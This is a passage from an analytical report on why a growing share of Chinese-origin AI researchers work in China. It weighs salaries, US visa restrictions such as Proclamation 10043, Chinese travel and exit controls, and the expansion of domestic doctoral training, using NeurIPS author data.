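New graduates outside the special schemes earn far less than the salaries in the headlines. A survey of 6,352 companies by the recruitment site 51job found that the starting salary for top algorithm jobs was 27,000 yuan a month (Du, 2026, *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan*). Zhou's next internship pays more than that. The table compares the figures, with monthly salaries multiplied by twelve and no allowance for bonuses.

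| Job in China, 2026 | Yuan a year | US dollars a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate in a top algorithm job | 324,000 | 48,000 | Du |
| Average newly posted AI job | 758,000 | 113,000 | 财新网 |
| Researcher at Tencent's model group, advertised | 720,000 to 1.08 million | 107,000 to 161,000 | 紫牛新闻 |
| AI scientist or technical head, average | 1.6 million | 238,000 | 杨 |
| New doctorate in a core Top Seed job | over 6 million | about 900,000 | 杨 |
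| Highest packages for elite specialists | 20 million | 3 million | ChinaTechNews |

AI jobs in China look good next to other jobs there. The country's official urban youth unemployment rate went above 20 percent in 2023, according to Brookings, while AI roles account for more than 80 percent of Alibaba's latest graduate openings and more than 90 percent of Baidu's, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (2026). But this comparison explains why a student in China would choose AI over another field, not why an AI researcher would choose China over another country. In 2017, AI jobs in China already paid 35 to 50 percent more than other jobs for people with the same degree, according to Dai's *China's science graduates can earn more than bankers*, yet two years later most of the country's leading AI researchers were abroad.

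### What researchers say about their reasons

*The Economist* spoke with early-career Chinese-born researchers who had recently moved home from America or had gone back and forth between the two countries. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment, and some complained about long hours and fierce competition at China's fast-growing companies. But they said that a strong job market, interesting opportunities and being near their families outweighed those drawbacks.

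These answers support the jobs explanation, but the interviewees may not be representative. People who have just moved to China probably decided that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. A researcher who weighed the same things and stayed in California would have been less likely to be interviewed. The interviewees had also all lived abroad, whereas much of the rise in retention may come from researchers who have never left China and may have different reasons for staying.

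Yang Ling also told 彭 that new PhD graduates from Peking and Tsinghua now go straight into core projects and displace the people working on them, and that cleverer arrivals may displace those graduates two years later. This competition was one reason Yang Ling left for a postdoc at Princeton before returning to Peking University. Yang Ling expects the shortage of AI talent to ease within five years, as universities train more people and the industry's growth slows. A student starting a doctorate in 2026 will reach the job market at about that time.

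Chips are the other serious drawback. Sheehan and Zhuang regard access to the most advanced ones as a major American advantage. Wu and colleagues conclude from the job postings that Chinese companies still depend on chips from the American company Nvidia. Their best guess is that the companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, a Chinese AI leader describes the country's researchers as experts at getting the most out of few chips, but too risk-averse to invent something new.

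A shortage of chips weakens Sheehan and Zhuang's case more than Ma's. Fewer chips mean fewer and smaller experiments, and a high salary does not make up for that if someone wants the job for the experiments. Students seem to know this, since company dinners like the ones Zhou attended are partly a chance to find out how much computing power each employer has. However, Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones despite the shortage, so the work on offer is evidently still near the frontier.

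### Whether Chinese jobs improved relative to American ones

Good jobs in China can explain why more researchers now stay, but only if those jobs improved relative to jobs abroad. Suppose Lin Yue, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, would accept $60,000 a year less to live near her family. If an American job pays $180,000 and a Chinese one pays $100,000, the difference is $80,000 and she leaves. If the Chinese salary rises to $130,000, the difference falls to $50,000 and she stays. If both salaries instead rise by $30,000, the difference remains $80,000 and she still leaves.

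The example helps the jobs explanation in one way, because Chinese pay only has to be close enough to American pay for other considerations to decide where people live. Ma suggests the two are nearly equal. People presumably valued being near family as much in 2022 as in 2025, so that alone can't explain why more of them stayed, but it can make a modest improvement in Chinese jobs lead to a large change in where people live.

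But American pay also rose sharply. 宁 recounts reports from July 2025 that Meta was offering leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size. Less famous researchers have also done well. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, holds $700,000 of its equity, although he thinks the shares are overvalued and cannot sell them.

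At the very top, then, Chinese pay is not comparable to American pay, even if Meta's largest offers were well below the reported figure. Ma's description is much more accurate for new PhDs from the best laboratories. About $900,000 a year is a very good offer for someone straight out of university in either country. 宁 repeats two unconfirmed reports that JD.com offered a new graduate about 8 million yuan and that Nvidia offered a new PhD from Peking University a first-year package of about 2.9 million yuan. HCAMag's *China's AI talent hunt puts Singapore grads in global demand* describes Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance recruiting doctoral candidates at Singapore's universities in 2026 with packages that rival Silicon Valley's.

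Tax differences matter little for high earners. China taxes income above 960,000 yuan a year at 45 percent, while the top federal rate in the United States is 37 percent and California adds 12 or 13 percent for the highest incomes. Living costs matter more, especially for people with lower salaries. If life in Beijing costs half as much as in San Francisco, a salary of 27,000 yuan a month buys what about $96,000 a year would buy there. That narrows the gap considerably, but large American technology companies still pay new engineers more.

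Hardly anyone chooses between Meta's largest offer and ByteDance's. Most graduates compare ordinary offers, so a bidding war over a few hundred people in California should not affect where they go. For the same reason, Top Seed salaries cannot be why most people stay. Average pay on Maimai is a better guide to ordinary offers, and it has been just above 60,000 yuan a month for several years, according to Caixin Global. Such a small change in average pay is a poor explanation for a 12-point rise in retention, unless ordinary pay abroad fell or researchers' pay rose much faster than the average.

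The researchers in the 2025 sample had already chosen where to work or study by December 2025, so the pay offers of 2026 can't have influenced them, and even the big increases of 2025 came too late for many. Doctoral students in the sample may not have had any job offers. The prospect of a good career in China could have influenced these people earlier, and the growing number of places to do frontier research probably contributed more to that prospect than salaries did.

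## The explanation that leaving China has become harder

Some researchers stay in China because another country refuses them a visa. Ma and Yang think tighter US visa rules are one likely cause of the higher retention rate. China has also begun to control the travel of some AI specialists, and a few researchers stay because the government will not let them leave. The table lists the main measures and whether they came early enough to affect where the authors at the December 2025 conference were working or studying.

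| Measure | Date | Whom it affects | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: China Initiative prosecutions | November 2018 to February 2022 | Mostly people accused of spying, stealing technology or hiding ties to China | Yes |
| US: Proclamation 10043 | Since June 2020 | Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain military links | Yes |
| US: plan to revoke Chinese students' visas | May 2025 | Students with Communist Party ties or in "critical fields" | Hardly |
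| US: $100,000 fee for H-1B work visas | Since September 2025 | Employers hiring foreigners from abroad | No |
| US: four-year limit on student admission | July 2026 | Foreign students of all nationalities | No |
| China: travel approval at private AI companies | Reported in May 2026 | Selected founders, executives and researchers | No |
| China: exit bans for breaking export controls | Since 15 September 2026 | Citizens who break technology rules | No |

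Papers for the 2025 conference were due in May 2025, when most authors already held the job or student position they listed. Measures introduced that month or later could have affected only the few who moved in the second half of the year.

### Whom Proclamation 10043 bars

President Donald Trump signed Proclamation 10043 on 29 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 June. The proclamation targets China's "military-civil fusion strategy", which it defines as efforts to acquire foreign technology and divert it to the Chinese armed forces.

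The order applies to Chinese citizens who apply for an F or J visa to study or do research in the United States above undergraduate level. F visas are for students, and J visas, which are common among postdocs, are for exchange visitors. The order bars applicants who have ever worked, studied or done research at an organisation in China that carries out or supports the strategy, or who currently receive funding from one.

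Suppose Lin Yue, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, applied in 2021 for a visa to start a doctorate in Illinois. She would probably get it with a bachelor's degree from Zhejiang University, but probably not with one from the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that grew out of China's arms industry. A later master's degree from a civilian university would not help her, because her earlier study at Harbin would still count against her.

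A consular officer makes the decision, and applicants cannot easily predict it. The US government has not published a list of the relevant organisations, and the proclamation gives the Secretary of State "sole discretion" to identify the people it covers. Boston University told its students in *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* that the State Department "may deny" applicants with such links, but that most Boston University students should still qualify.

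The officer also has to consider the applicant's field, because the proclamation exempts people in fields that would not contribute to military-civil fusion. This exemption could help a historian from Harbin but is unlikely to help Lin. The immigration law firm Law and Border directs applicants to a State Department fact sheet that lists AI, semiconductors and quantum computing among the covered fields.

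Other exemptions cover permanent residents, spouses of US citizens, and anyone whose entry the government considers in the national interest. An applicant who qualifies for no exemption has little recourse, because the proclamation creates no right enforceable in court and American judges rarely review visa refusals.

The proclamation also told the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of students already in the United States who met its criteria. Since 2018 the State Department has also limited some Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields to one-year visas. A student who goes home after the visa expires needs a new one to return, and has to pass the same screening again.

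The order does not cover work visas. A Harbin graduate whom it keeps out of a doctoral programme could in principle still take a job at an American company on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers. But people have usually got such jobs by first earning an American graduate degree, so the order can also keep people out of American companies.

### How many visas it has cost

The State Department said in September 2020 that it had revoked the visas of more than 1,000 Chinese citizens under the proclamation. Its annual visa statistics show 1,964 refusals on the same grounds in the fiscal year ending September 2021. These are the most reliable counts of the proclamation's direct effect, but they cover all fields, not just AI.

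An early forecast in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) was higher. It estimated that the order could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the about 19,000 Chinese students then starting American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. The forecast depended on guesses about which universities officers would treat as military-linked.

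Refusals at the 2021 rate cannot plausibly explain the whole rise in retention. If the retention rate had stayed at 57 percent, about 700 fewer of the 5,903 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2025 sample would have been in China. Five years of refusals at the 2021 rate would total nearly 10,000, so to account for those 700, about one in fourteen of the people refused would have to be in Carnegie China's sample and working in China. That is too many, because AI is only one of the fields concerned and most doctoral students in it have no NeurIPS paper in a given year. At 5,000 refusals a year, the proportion would be one in 35, which is still high but no longer absurd.

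The count of refusals leaves out people who did not apply because they expected to be refused. A student from Harbin who hears that two older classmates failed to get visas may not bother with American applications. People deterred this way could easily outnumber those refused, which is the main reason to think the proclamation matters more than the official count suggests. The proclamation also affects more people each year, and by 2025 almost every Chinese doctoral student in the United States had started after it took effect.

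The order is still in force and will remain so until a president terminates it. Joe Biden left it in place, and the University of Massachusetts (2020) updated its guidance on it in August 2024. In November 2026, Ma was still calling for its repeal.

### American measures since 2025

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party ties or in critical fields. He also promised closer scrutiny of new visa applications from China and Hong Kong. This policy, carried out as announced, would have affected far more people than Proclamation 10043. But two weeks later Trump said that Chinese students were welcome as part of a trade agreement, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them.

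The announcement came at about the same time as a pause of several weeks in student visa interviews worldwide. Some students due to start that autumn may have changed their plans, but hardly any of them could have been in the United States in time to write a paper there for the 2025 conference. The episode is more likely to affect later surveys, since a student choosing between a doctorate at Tsinghua and one in Illinois has to consider what a government might do over five or six years.

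On 19 September 2025 Trump then signed Proclamation 10973, which requires employers to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B worker from abroad. They had previously paid a few thousand dollars. The immigration service said in October that the fee does not apply to foreign students already in the country who switch to a work visa. Lin's American employer would therefore pay nothing extra if it hired her as she finished her doctorate in Illinois, but it would owe $100,000 if it hired her straight from Hangzhou. The fee makes an American degree more useful for getting a job in the United States, and it most affects people who did all their training in China.

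Proclamation 10973 was due to lapse after twelve months unless the president extended it. The White House issued a second proclamation on the same subject, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026), three days before the deadline. The timing suggests that the second proclamation extended the first.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security stopped admitting foreign students for as long as their studies lasted and limited each admission to four years. American doctorates in science usually take five or six, so a typical doctoral student will have to ask the government for more time to finish. The administration says the change will combat visa fraud and strengthen national security, according to *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026). Legal experts have condemned it. The four-year limit applies to students from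 every country. The complaint of discrimination described in *China threatens 'countermeasures' after DHS cuts journalists' visa duration* (Rowe, 2026) was about a separate part of the rule that treats Chinese journalists more harshly.

### The China Initiative and the fear it left

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also used it against professors who had allegedly hidden Chinese jobs or grants from their universities or American funding agencies. In many of those cases, prosecutors did not accuse the professor of passing secrets to China.

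Several of the best-known cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, had his last remaining conviction overturned by an appeals court in 2024. MIT Technology Review reviewed the initiative's cases in 2021 and found that nearly nine in ten of the people charged were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. Some of the others were still awaiting trial or lived in China, out of reach of American courts, so the conviction rate somewhat understates the prosecutors' success.

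The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said the initiative had created a perception of bias but denied that prosecutors had acted out of prejudice. The House voted to revive it in 2024, but the bill did not become law.

The most quoted evidence of its effect is a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns for such researchers, ran the survey between December 2021 and March 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Of those who had held federal research grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying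 for them. Yet 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

These answers are good evidence of widespread fear, but they may overstate how common it was. Professors who felt threatened had more reason than their colleagues to answer a campaign group's questions. The survey also took place in the last months of the initiative, after two years of pandemic-related attacks on Asian Americans. And people who think about leaving often do not leave.

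The survey is less useful for explaining why young people stay in China, because it asked professors who were already in the United States, many of them for decades. Their fears could still affect students in China, who may hear from a former classmate or prospective supervisor that the United States is no longer safe for Chinese scientists. Of the professors surveyed, 86 percent thought it was harder to recruit the best foreign students than it had been five years earlier.

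### The dispute over the restrictions

The main argument for restrictions is in Proclamation 10043, which says China is running a "wide-ranging and heavily resourced campaign" to acquire American technology, partly to modernize its military. It says Chinese authorities use some graduate students and postdocs to collect that technology. The White House said in 2020 that the proclamation would stop China from using graduate students to steal intellectual property.

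People can defend these visa refusals without believing that most of the students are spies. A doctoral student learns things in a laboratory that never appear in papers, such as why an experiment failed and how to fix it. Someone who later works at a Chinese weapons institute brings that knowledge with them, even if they had no such plan when they arrived. Consular officers cannot predict who will do this, but they can see where an applicant studied, and the Seven Sons supply many of the Chinese arms industry's engineers. On this view, refusing one or two thousand applicants a year does little harm compared with the risk of admitting them.

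Some of the espionage cases also ended in convictions. In 2022 an American court sentenced Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China.

Critics reply that the proclamation punishes people for where they went to university rather than for anything they did. The Seven Sons are large institutions with many civilian students, and teenagers often choose them based on examination scores or distance from home. The order also misses people it might be expected to cover. It exempts undergraduates, who may later do sensitive research. It also does not apply to employees with work visas, although companies hold the most valuable AI secrets and Ding took his files from Google.

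If the Harbin graduate can't come to Illinois, he or she will probably do a doctorate in China instead, perhaps at a university that works with the military. The United States then loses a researcher who might have stayed, and the Chinese armed forces may gain one who would otherwise have been unavailable to them. The strength of this argument depends on how many Chinese graduates stay in the United States after their degrees. If most do, exclusion keeps more talent out of the United States than it denies China.

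In AI, the critics have the better case on open university research. Researchers post most of their methods online, and a student in Harbin can read a NeurIPS paper on the same day as a student in Illinois. The defenders' argument about unwritten knowledge is stronger for frontier companies, which publish little about how they train their best models. But that argument supports better security at those companies, which a ban on student visas does little to provide.

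In November 2026, Ma wrote in *The Washington Post* that the US government should rescind Proclamation 10043, though the Carnegie data alone can't show how many more graduates would come to the United States if it did.

Others want fewer Chinese students. In March 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called the student visa system a "Trojan horse" and asked six universities for details of their Chinese students. The same month, Representative Riley Moore introduced a bill to end student visas for Chinese citizens. Moolenaar and Moore want to stop American universities from training people who might one day work for a rival, so they would not see a higher retention rate in China as a policy failure.

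### China's travel controls on AI staff

China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and prominent university researchers for years. In 2026 it extended such controls to private AI companies, as Bloomberg reported in May. According to ThePrint's reprint of that report, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), some people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including founders, executives and researchers, now need official approval before they travel abroad.

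Officials choose people for the list by how important they consider each person to the country, not simply by rank or employer. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on it. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not need permission. The report relies on people who spoke anonymously, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry responded to questions.

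The practice may be older at DeepSeek than elsewhere. The Information reported in March 2025 that the company's owner was holding some employees' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that top researchers are being asked to hand their passports to their employers, but it dates the start of the controls at DeepSeek to early 2026. Around March 2025, officials also advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, but did not forbid it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ThePrint cites.

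Even the earlier date makes little difference to the 2025 sample. DeepSeek's research staff is small, and advice against visiting California is weaker than a ban on moving there. Universities employ much of the sample, and the older controls on university researchers could have kept some senior professors in China. But those controls were already in place when most leading Chinese AI researchers were still abroad, so they can't explain the rise in retention unless the authorities tightened them after 2019.

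Since September 2026, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives have also needed approval even for short trips abroad, according to a second Bloomberg report summarized in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (黃馨慧, 2026) on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. This is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether the families of everyone on the list have to comply. A relative who remains in China gives an executive a reason to return, so the rule makes it harder to turn a business trip into a permanent move.

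### The Manus case

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Its founders built the company in China, then moved it to Singapore. Meta bought it in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion, and Chinese regulators began investigating almost immediately, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

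The authorities barred two of the co-founders from leaving China during the investigation, according to a Financial Times report cited by ThePrint. China blocked the purchase in April 2026. In August Manus announced that it would become independent again, which CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) attributes to the regulators' ban.

The travel ban covered two named people in one investigation, but it matters because it showed that moving a company's headquarters to Singapore did not put its founders beyond Beijing's reach once they were back in China. Other founders may conclude that they should leave before they have anything valuable to take, or avoid visiting home while a sale is under way.

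### The exit rules of September 2026

China gave such bans a firmer legal basis with rules that Premier Li Qiang signed in July. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) presents the rules mainly as a way to standardize border procedures and protect travellers. Much of the text covers matters such as safety warnings and visa agents, but Article 4 is the most relevant to AI specialists.

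Under that article, the commerce ministry and other central government departments can stop a citizen from leaving China. This ban applies only to people who have broken rules, such as those on export controls or the import and export of technology, in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Bans for other offences in the article last six months to three years, but this one has no set length. The authorities must normally explain a ban in writing and say how to challenge it. They can withhold the explanation if they think it could affect national security, so some people may learn of their ban only at the airport.

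Lawyers disagree about whom the article covers. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, connects it with the Manus travel ban in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026). It considers the article a clear legal basis for stopping people who may threaten national security, even if they have not broken a specific export rule. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, think the article applies only to someone who has committed a violation, and that a person's job or employer is not enough by itself. The wording supports Song and Guan, though a phrase covering "other regulations" gives officials wide discretion to find a violation.

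If Song and Guan are right, the rules do not authorize the travel approvals that Bloomberg described, because officials choose those people for their importance rather than for anything they have done. An AI researcher can therefore face two obstacles. Suppose Lin returns from Illinois, joins a laboratory in Beijing and later accepts an offer from a competitor in California. If officials consider her strategically important, she may need permission to travel even if she has broken no rule. If she also takes controlled code, the commerce ministry can ban her from leaving under Article 4.

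Song and Guan advise companies to be careful when an employee joins an overseas competitor or a core team moves abroad. They also suggest considering whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could amount to a transfer of controlled technology. Such advice could discourage a cautious engineer who has done nothing wrong from moving abroad. A new graduate leaving for a doctorate has much less to fear, since few students know about technology that China controls. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has also said the rules are not aimed at ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel.

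These restrictions came too late to affect the 2025 retention rate, and they could raise or lower later rates. Permits and passport controls will probably keep some senior people in China. But Bloomberg's reporters warned that engineers with international ambitions may now go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to stop. Chinese researchers already in California also have a new reason to hesitate to return, because taking a senior job in Beijing could mean needing permission to leave again.

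## The explanation that more researchers now train entirely in China

Retention may also have risen because China's universities now train many more AI researchers. Suppose 100 Chinese graduates start AI doctorates abroad each year and another 100 start them in China. If Chinese universities then add 100 places and fill them with people who would otherwise have taken software jobs, the share of new doctoral students who are in China rises from half to two-thirds, even though the same number still go abroad.

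MacroPolo offered a version of this explanation in 2023. China's share of top researchers had grown from 29 to 47 percent in three years, so its analysts found it "no surprise" that more of them were working in Chinese industry. But a larger pool only explains why the number of researchers staying in China rose, since the retention rate doesn't change if the same proportion leaves. The explanation works only if most of the growth came from people who trained in China and remained there.

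### How much of China's rise comes from the larger pool

The share of all authors who work in China is roughly the share who are of Chinese origin multiplied by the retention rate. By this report's arithmetic, that is 0.46 × 0.57 = 26 percent for 2022 and 0.57 × 0.69 = 39 percent for 2025. The actual shares were about a percentage point higher because they also include people who work in China with a foreign first degree. There are few such people, even though The Straits Times reported that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered them large research grants over the past two years.

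Growth in the pool alone would have raised China's share by about 6 points, and higher retention alone would have raised it by between 5 and 6. The remaining point or so comes from applying the higher retention rate to a larger pool. If that remainder is split equally, the larger pool accounts for about 7 of the 13 points and higher retention for about 6. The same calculation for 2019 to 2022 gives a rise of 16 points, which also divides almost evenly between the two.

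The 7 points help explain how China overtook the United States as a place of work, but not why retention rose. The other 6 points relate to retention and could reflect changed decisions, more training at home, or both.

### The number of Chinese researchers abroad

Chinese-origin researchers working outside China fell only from about 20 to 18 percent of all authors. The conference more than doubled in size over the same period, so the number of these researchers probably rose. Paper Digest's *NeurIPS 2022 Highlights* (2022) lists about 9,900 authors for that year's conference, and Carnegie China counted 25,677 for 2025. The table applies the published shares to those totals to give a rough estimate for each year.

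| Chinese-origin authors (estimates) | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 2,600 | 10,100 | 3.9 times |
| Working outside China | 2,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 times |
| … of whom in the US | 1,500 | 3,100 | 2.1 times |

These estimates assume that the shares in each sample apply to all authors at that year's conference, including the 60 percent of 2025 authors whose records were incomplete. They also assume that both lists count each person once.

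The number of Chinese-origin researchers abroad would still have increased even if either assumption were off by a fairly large amount. Carnegie China's 2025 sample alone contains 1,847 of them. The full total could be no higher than 2,000 only if about 150 of the 15,397 authors left out of the sample belonged to that group, which is 1 percent, compared with 18 percent of the sample. The 2022 total could also be too low. NeurIPS (2022) gives an official count of 2,905 accepted papers, almost exactly half the 2025 number. If the number of authors had also only doubled, there would have been about 2,600 Chinese-origin researchers abroad in 2022, still far fewer than the 2025 estimate of 4,600.

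By this estimate, the group abroad more than doubled and the group in China nearly quadrupled, so a shortage of Chinese researchers abroad can't explain the rise in retention. Emigration did not necessarily double, because a conference that accepts twice as many papers includes many people who were already abroad in 2022 but had no paper at the conference that year.

If retention had stayed at 57 percent, about 6,400 of the Chinese-origin authors in 2025 would have been abroad, 1,800 more than the estimated number. The competing explanations are about why those 1,800 people were in China instead. Some may have turned down a place abroad or failed to get a visa, and others may never have considered leaving.

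### Where researchers trained and where they work

People tend to work where they did their graduate studies. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) found that 35 percent of the Chinese-origin authors at the 2018 conference had attended graduate school in China and 33 percent were at Chinese institutions. By 2025, three-fifths had continued their studies in China, according to *The Economist*, and 68 percent were based there.

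These figures allow a rough test of how much the shift in training matters. If *d* is the share who did their graduate training in China, *h* the share of that group now in China, and *f* the share of foreign-trained researchers who have returned, then:

retention = *d* × *h* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

*The Economist* puts *f* at 28 percent for 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. With *d* at 60 percent and retention at 68 percent, *h* must be about 95 percent. If only 35 percent had trained at home, as in 2018, and everything else about 2025 had been the same, retention would have been 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.28, or about 51 percent. The shift toward training at home therefore accounts for about 17 of the roughly 35 points by which retention rose from 2019. If the return rate had stayed at 12 percent instead, retention in 2025 would have been about 62 percent, so higher returns account for about 6 points.

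The 35 percent figure comes from a sample of only 69 people and could easily be off by 10 percentage points, which would put the effect of training anywhere from about 10 to 23 points. The formula also ignores people who never went to graduate school. *h* is high partly by definition, because a doctoral student in Beijing is training in China and, under the survey's probable rules, also counts as working there.

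Another source suggests that people are more mobile once they graduate. The *China AI Atlas*, an early version of a website by Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective that maps the field, used OpenReview profiles to study 10,969 researchers with Chinese affiliations who had published at leading conferences. It found that 79 percent of those with a Chinese doctorate were now in China. If that figure is closer to the true rate for graduates, some of today's home-trained students will leave, and the retention rate will fall once they have all found jobs.

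Returns have the opposite effect. The *Atlas* reports that researchers who come back usually do so after seven to ten years, so a survey with many young people counts as abroad some who will later return. Determining which effect is larger would require data on these students' later careers.

### The growth of Chinese degrees and doctorates

MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) traces the expansion of AI teaching in China's universities to 2012, when the government named AI a "special discipline" and dozens of universities set up programmes. Research spread from a handful of elite universities, such as Tsinghua and Peking University, to others in cities including Nanjing, Wuhan and Dalian. Zwetsloot's *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (2020) identifies better education at home as one of the three aims of the government's strategy, along with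 attracting Chinese people from overseas and attracting foreigners.

That early growth suggests that a larger supply of graduates doesn't by itself explain why more researchers stay. About 2,800 Chinese-origin researchers had papers at NeurIPS in the decade to 2018, and MacroPolo estimated that three-quarters of them were working abroad. China had produced many more graduates, but most of the best had left, usually for a doctorate. The increase in bachelor's degrees did little to keep researchers in China until more graduates also did their doctorates there.

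The number of undergraduate programmes has since grown much faster. Ma told The New York Times in 2024 that China had added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, over 300 of them at its most elite universities. In WRAL TechWire's reprint, *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, Ma added that many of these programmes teach more about using AI in industry and manufacturing than about the technology behind chatbots. Many of their graduates will never write a NeurIPS paper. Students who entered the first programmes in autumn 2018 graduated in 2022, so they could have been at most about three years into a doctorate by the 2025 conference. The programmes may have added researchers to the 2025 sample, but they can't have added many to the 2022 one.

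China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees across science and engineering in 2020, against 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The *AI Talent Report*, from President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, leaves out medicine and agriculture and finds that China awarded nearly six times as many science and engineering bachelor's degrees as the United States in 2022. The ratio depends a good deal on which subjects are counted. Either way, these degrees mainly affect how many researchers are of Chinese origin.

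Doctorates are more relevant to where people end up. The Council of Economic Advisers found that China awarded 65 percent more science and engineering doctorates than the United States in 2018 and 99 percent more in 2022. The American total was relatively flat, so the Chinese total must have grown by about a fifth in four years.

A one-fifth increase in doctorates is large for a university system, but the estimated number of Chinese-origin authors in China nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025. Unless doctorates grew much faster after 2022, they explain only a small part of that rise. The rest must come from computing expanding faster than other subjects, a larger proportion of researchers publishing at NeurIPS, or the growth of the conference itself. China's published statistics don't show how much each contributed, because they cover science and engineering only as two broad categories,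 without separate figures for computing.

Counts of AI researchers themselves show faster growth. *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, found a sharp increase in the number of top researchers who had trained in China. The *China AI Atlas* lists 164 people who finished doctorates in 2015 and 1,480 who finished in 2025, including 596 with Chinese doctorates. The site's developers had to infer the graduation years. They also included only people who had published between 2020 and 2025, which leaves out many earlier graduates who had stopped publishing by 2020. The ninefold increase is therefore too high, but the number of researchers probably still grew.

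The Council of Economic Advisers noted that the United States produced 90 percent more top AI researchers with PhDs than China, despite having half as many science and engineering doctorates. Brookings accepts that quality varies but argues that, in a system of China's size, even a small share of excellent graduates is a large number of people. The concern about quality applies less to the conference data, because NeurIPS authors have all passed the same review, wherever they studied.

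### How many leading scientists trained only in China

The shift toward training in China began before AI's recent growth and extends to other sciences. *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad* (Udesky, 2026), a report for *Nature*, describes a study by Jianan Huang, Cong Cao and Hong Liu of 3,534 members of China's national academies from 1905 to 2023. By 2023, more than 82 percent of the members of two of these academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had earned their highest degree at a Chinese university.

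Only about 25 percent of the members had never done full-time research overseas. Many of those with Chinese doctorates must therefore have worked abroad for some time and come back.

Academy members are a poor guide to the young authors at NeurIPS. Most finished their studies long ago, and election depends on more than research. Udesky cites another study that found a hometown connection to someone on the selection committee raised a candidate's chance of election by 39 percent. Although the academies show that a doctorate earned in China can lead to the top of Chinese science, we can't use them to estimate how many of today's AI students will go abroad after their doctorates.

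DeepSeek is the usual example of home-grown AI talent. *The Economist* reports that none of the core contributors to R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, had a foreign degree. In the Hoover Institution's wider group of DeepSeek researchers, the share who had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions fell from 55.2 to 53.5 percent in a year. Both findings can be true because recorded affiliations include jobs and visiting posts as well as degrees. But DeepSeek's staff has not become more home-grown as it has expanded, so the company is better evidence that China can train frontier researchers than that a growing share of them never leave.

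### Career rewards for conference papers

The number of authors in China can also rise because existing researchers there have more reason to submit papers. *The Economist* notes that scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion at Chinese institutions. A lecturer in Wuhan might therefore send a paper to NeurIPS instead of a local journal. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions in both 2022 and 2025. At that rate, every four additional papers of average quality produce one more accepted paper and several more authors in China. This raises the retention rate even though the lecturer has not moved and China has not trained anyone new.

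This can explain a rising retention rate only if the rewards grew faster in China than elsewhere. American universities value conference papers too, and a constant incentive would have affected every round of the survey. The evidence on how Chinese rewards have changed is mixed. Gi-Wook Shin, a sociologist at Stanford University, told Udesky that former students who returned to China a decade or so ago needed papers in leading Western journals for promotion, and that in the past five to seven years they have also come under pressure to publish in Chinese. Simon Marginson, a social scientist at the University of Bristol, says academics now have to do both. These remarks concern academics in general, and AI departments may have different rules.

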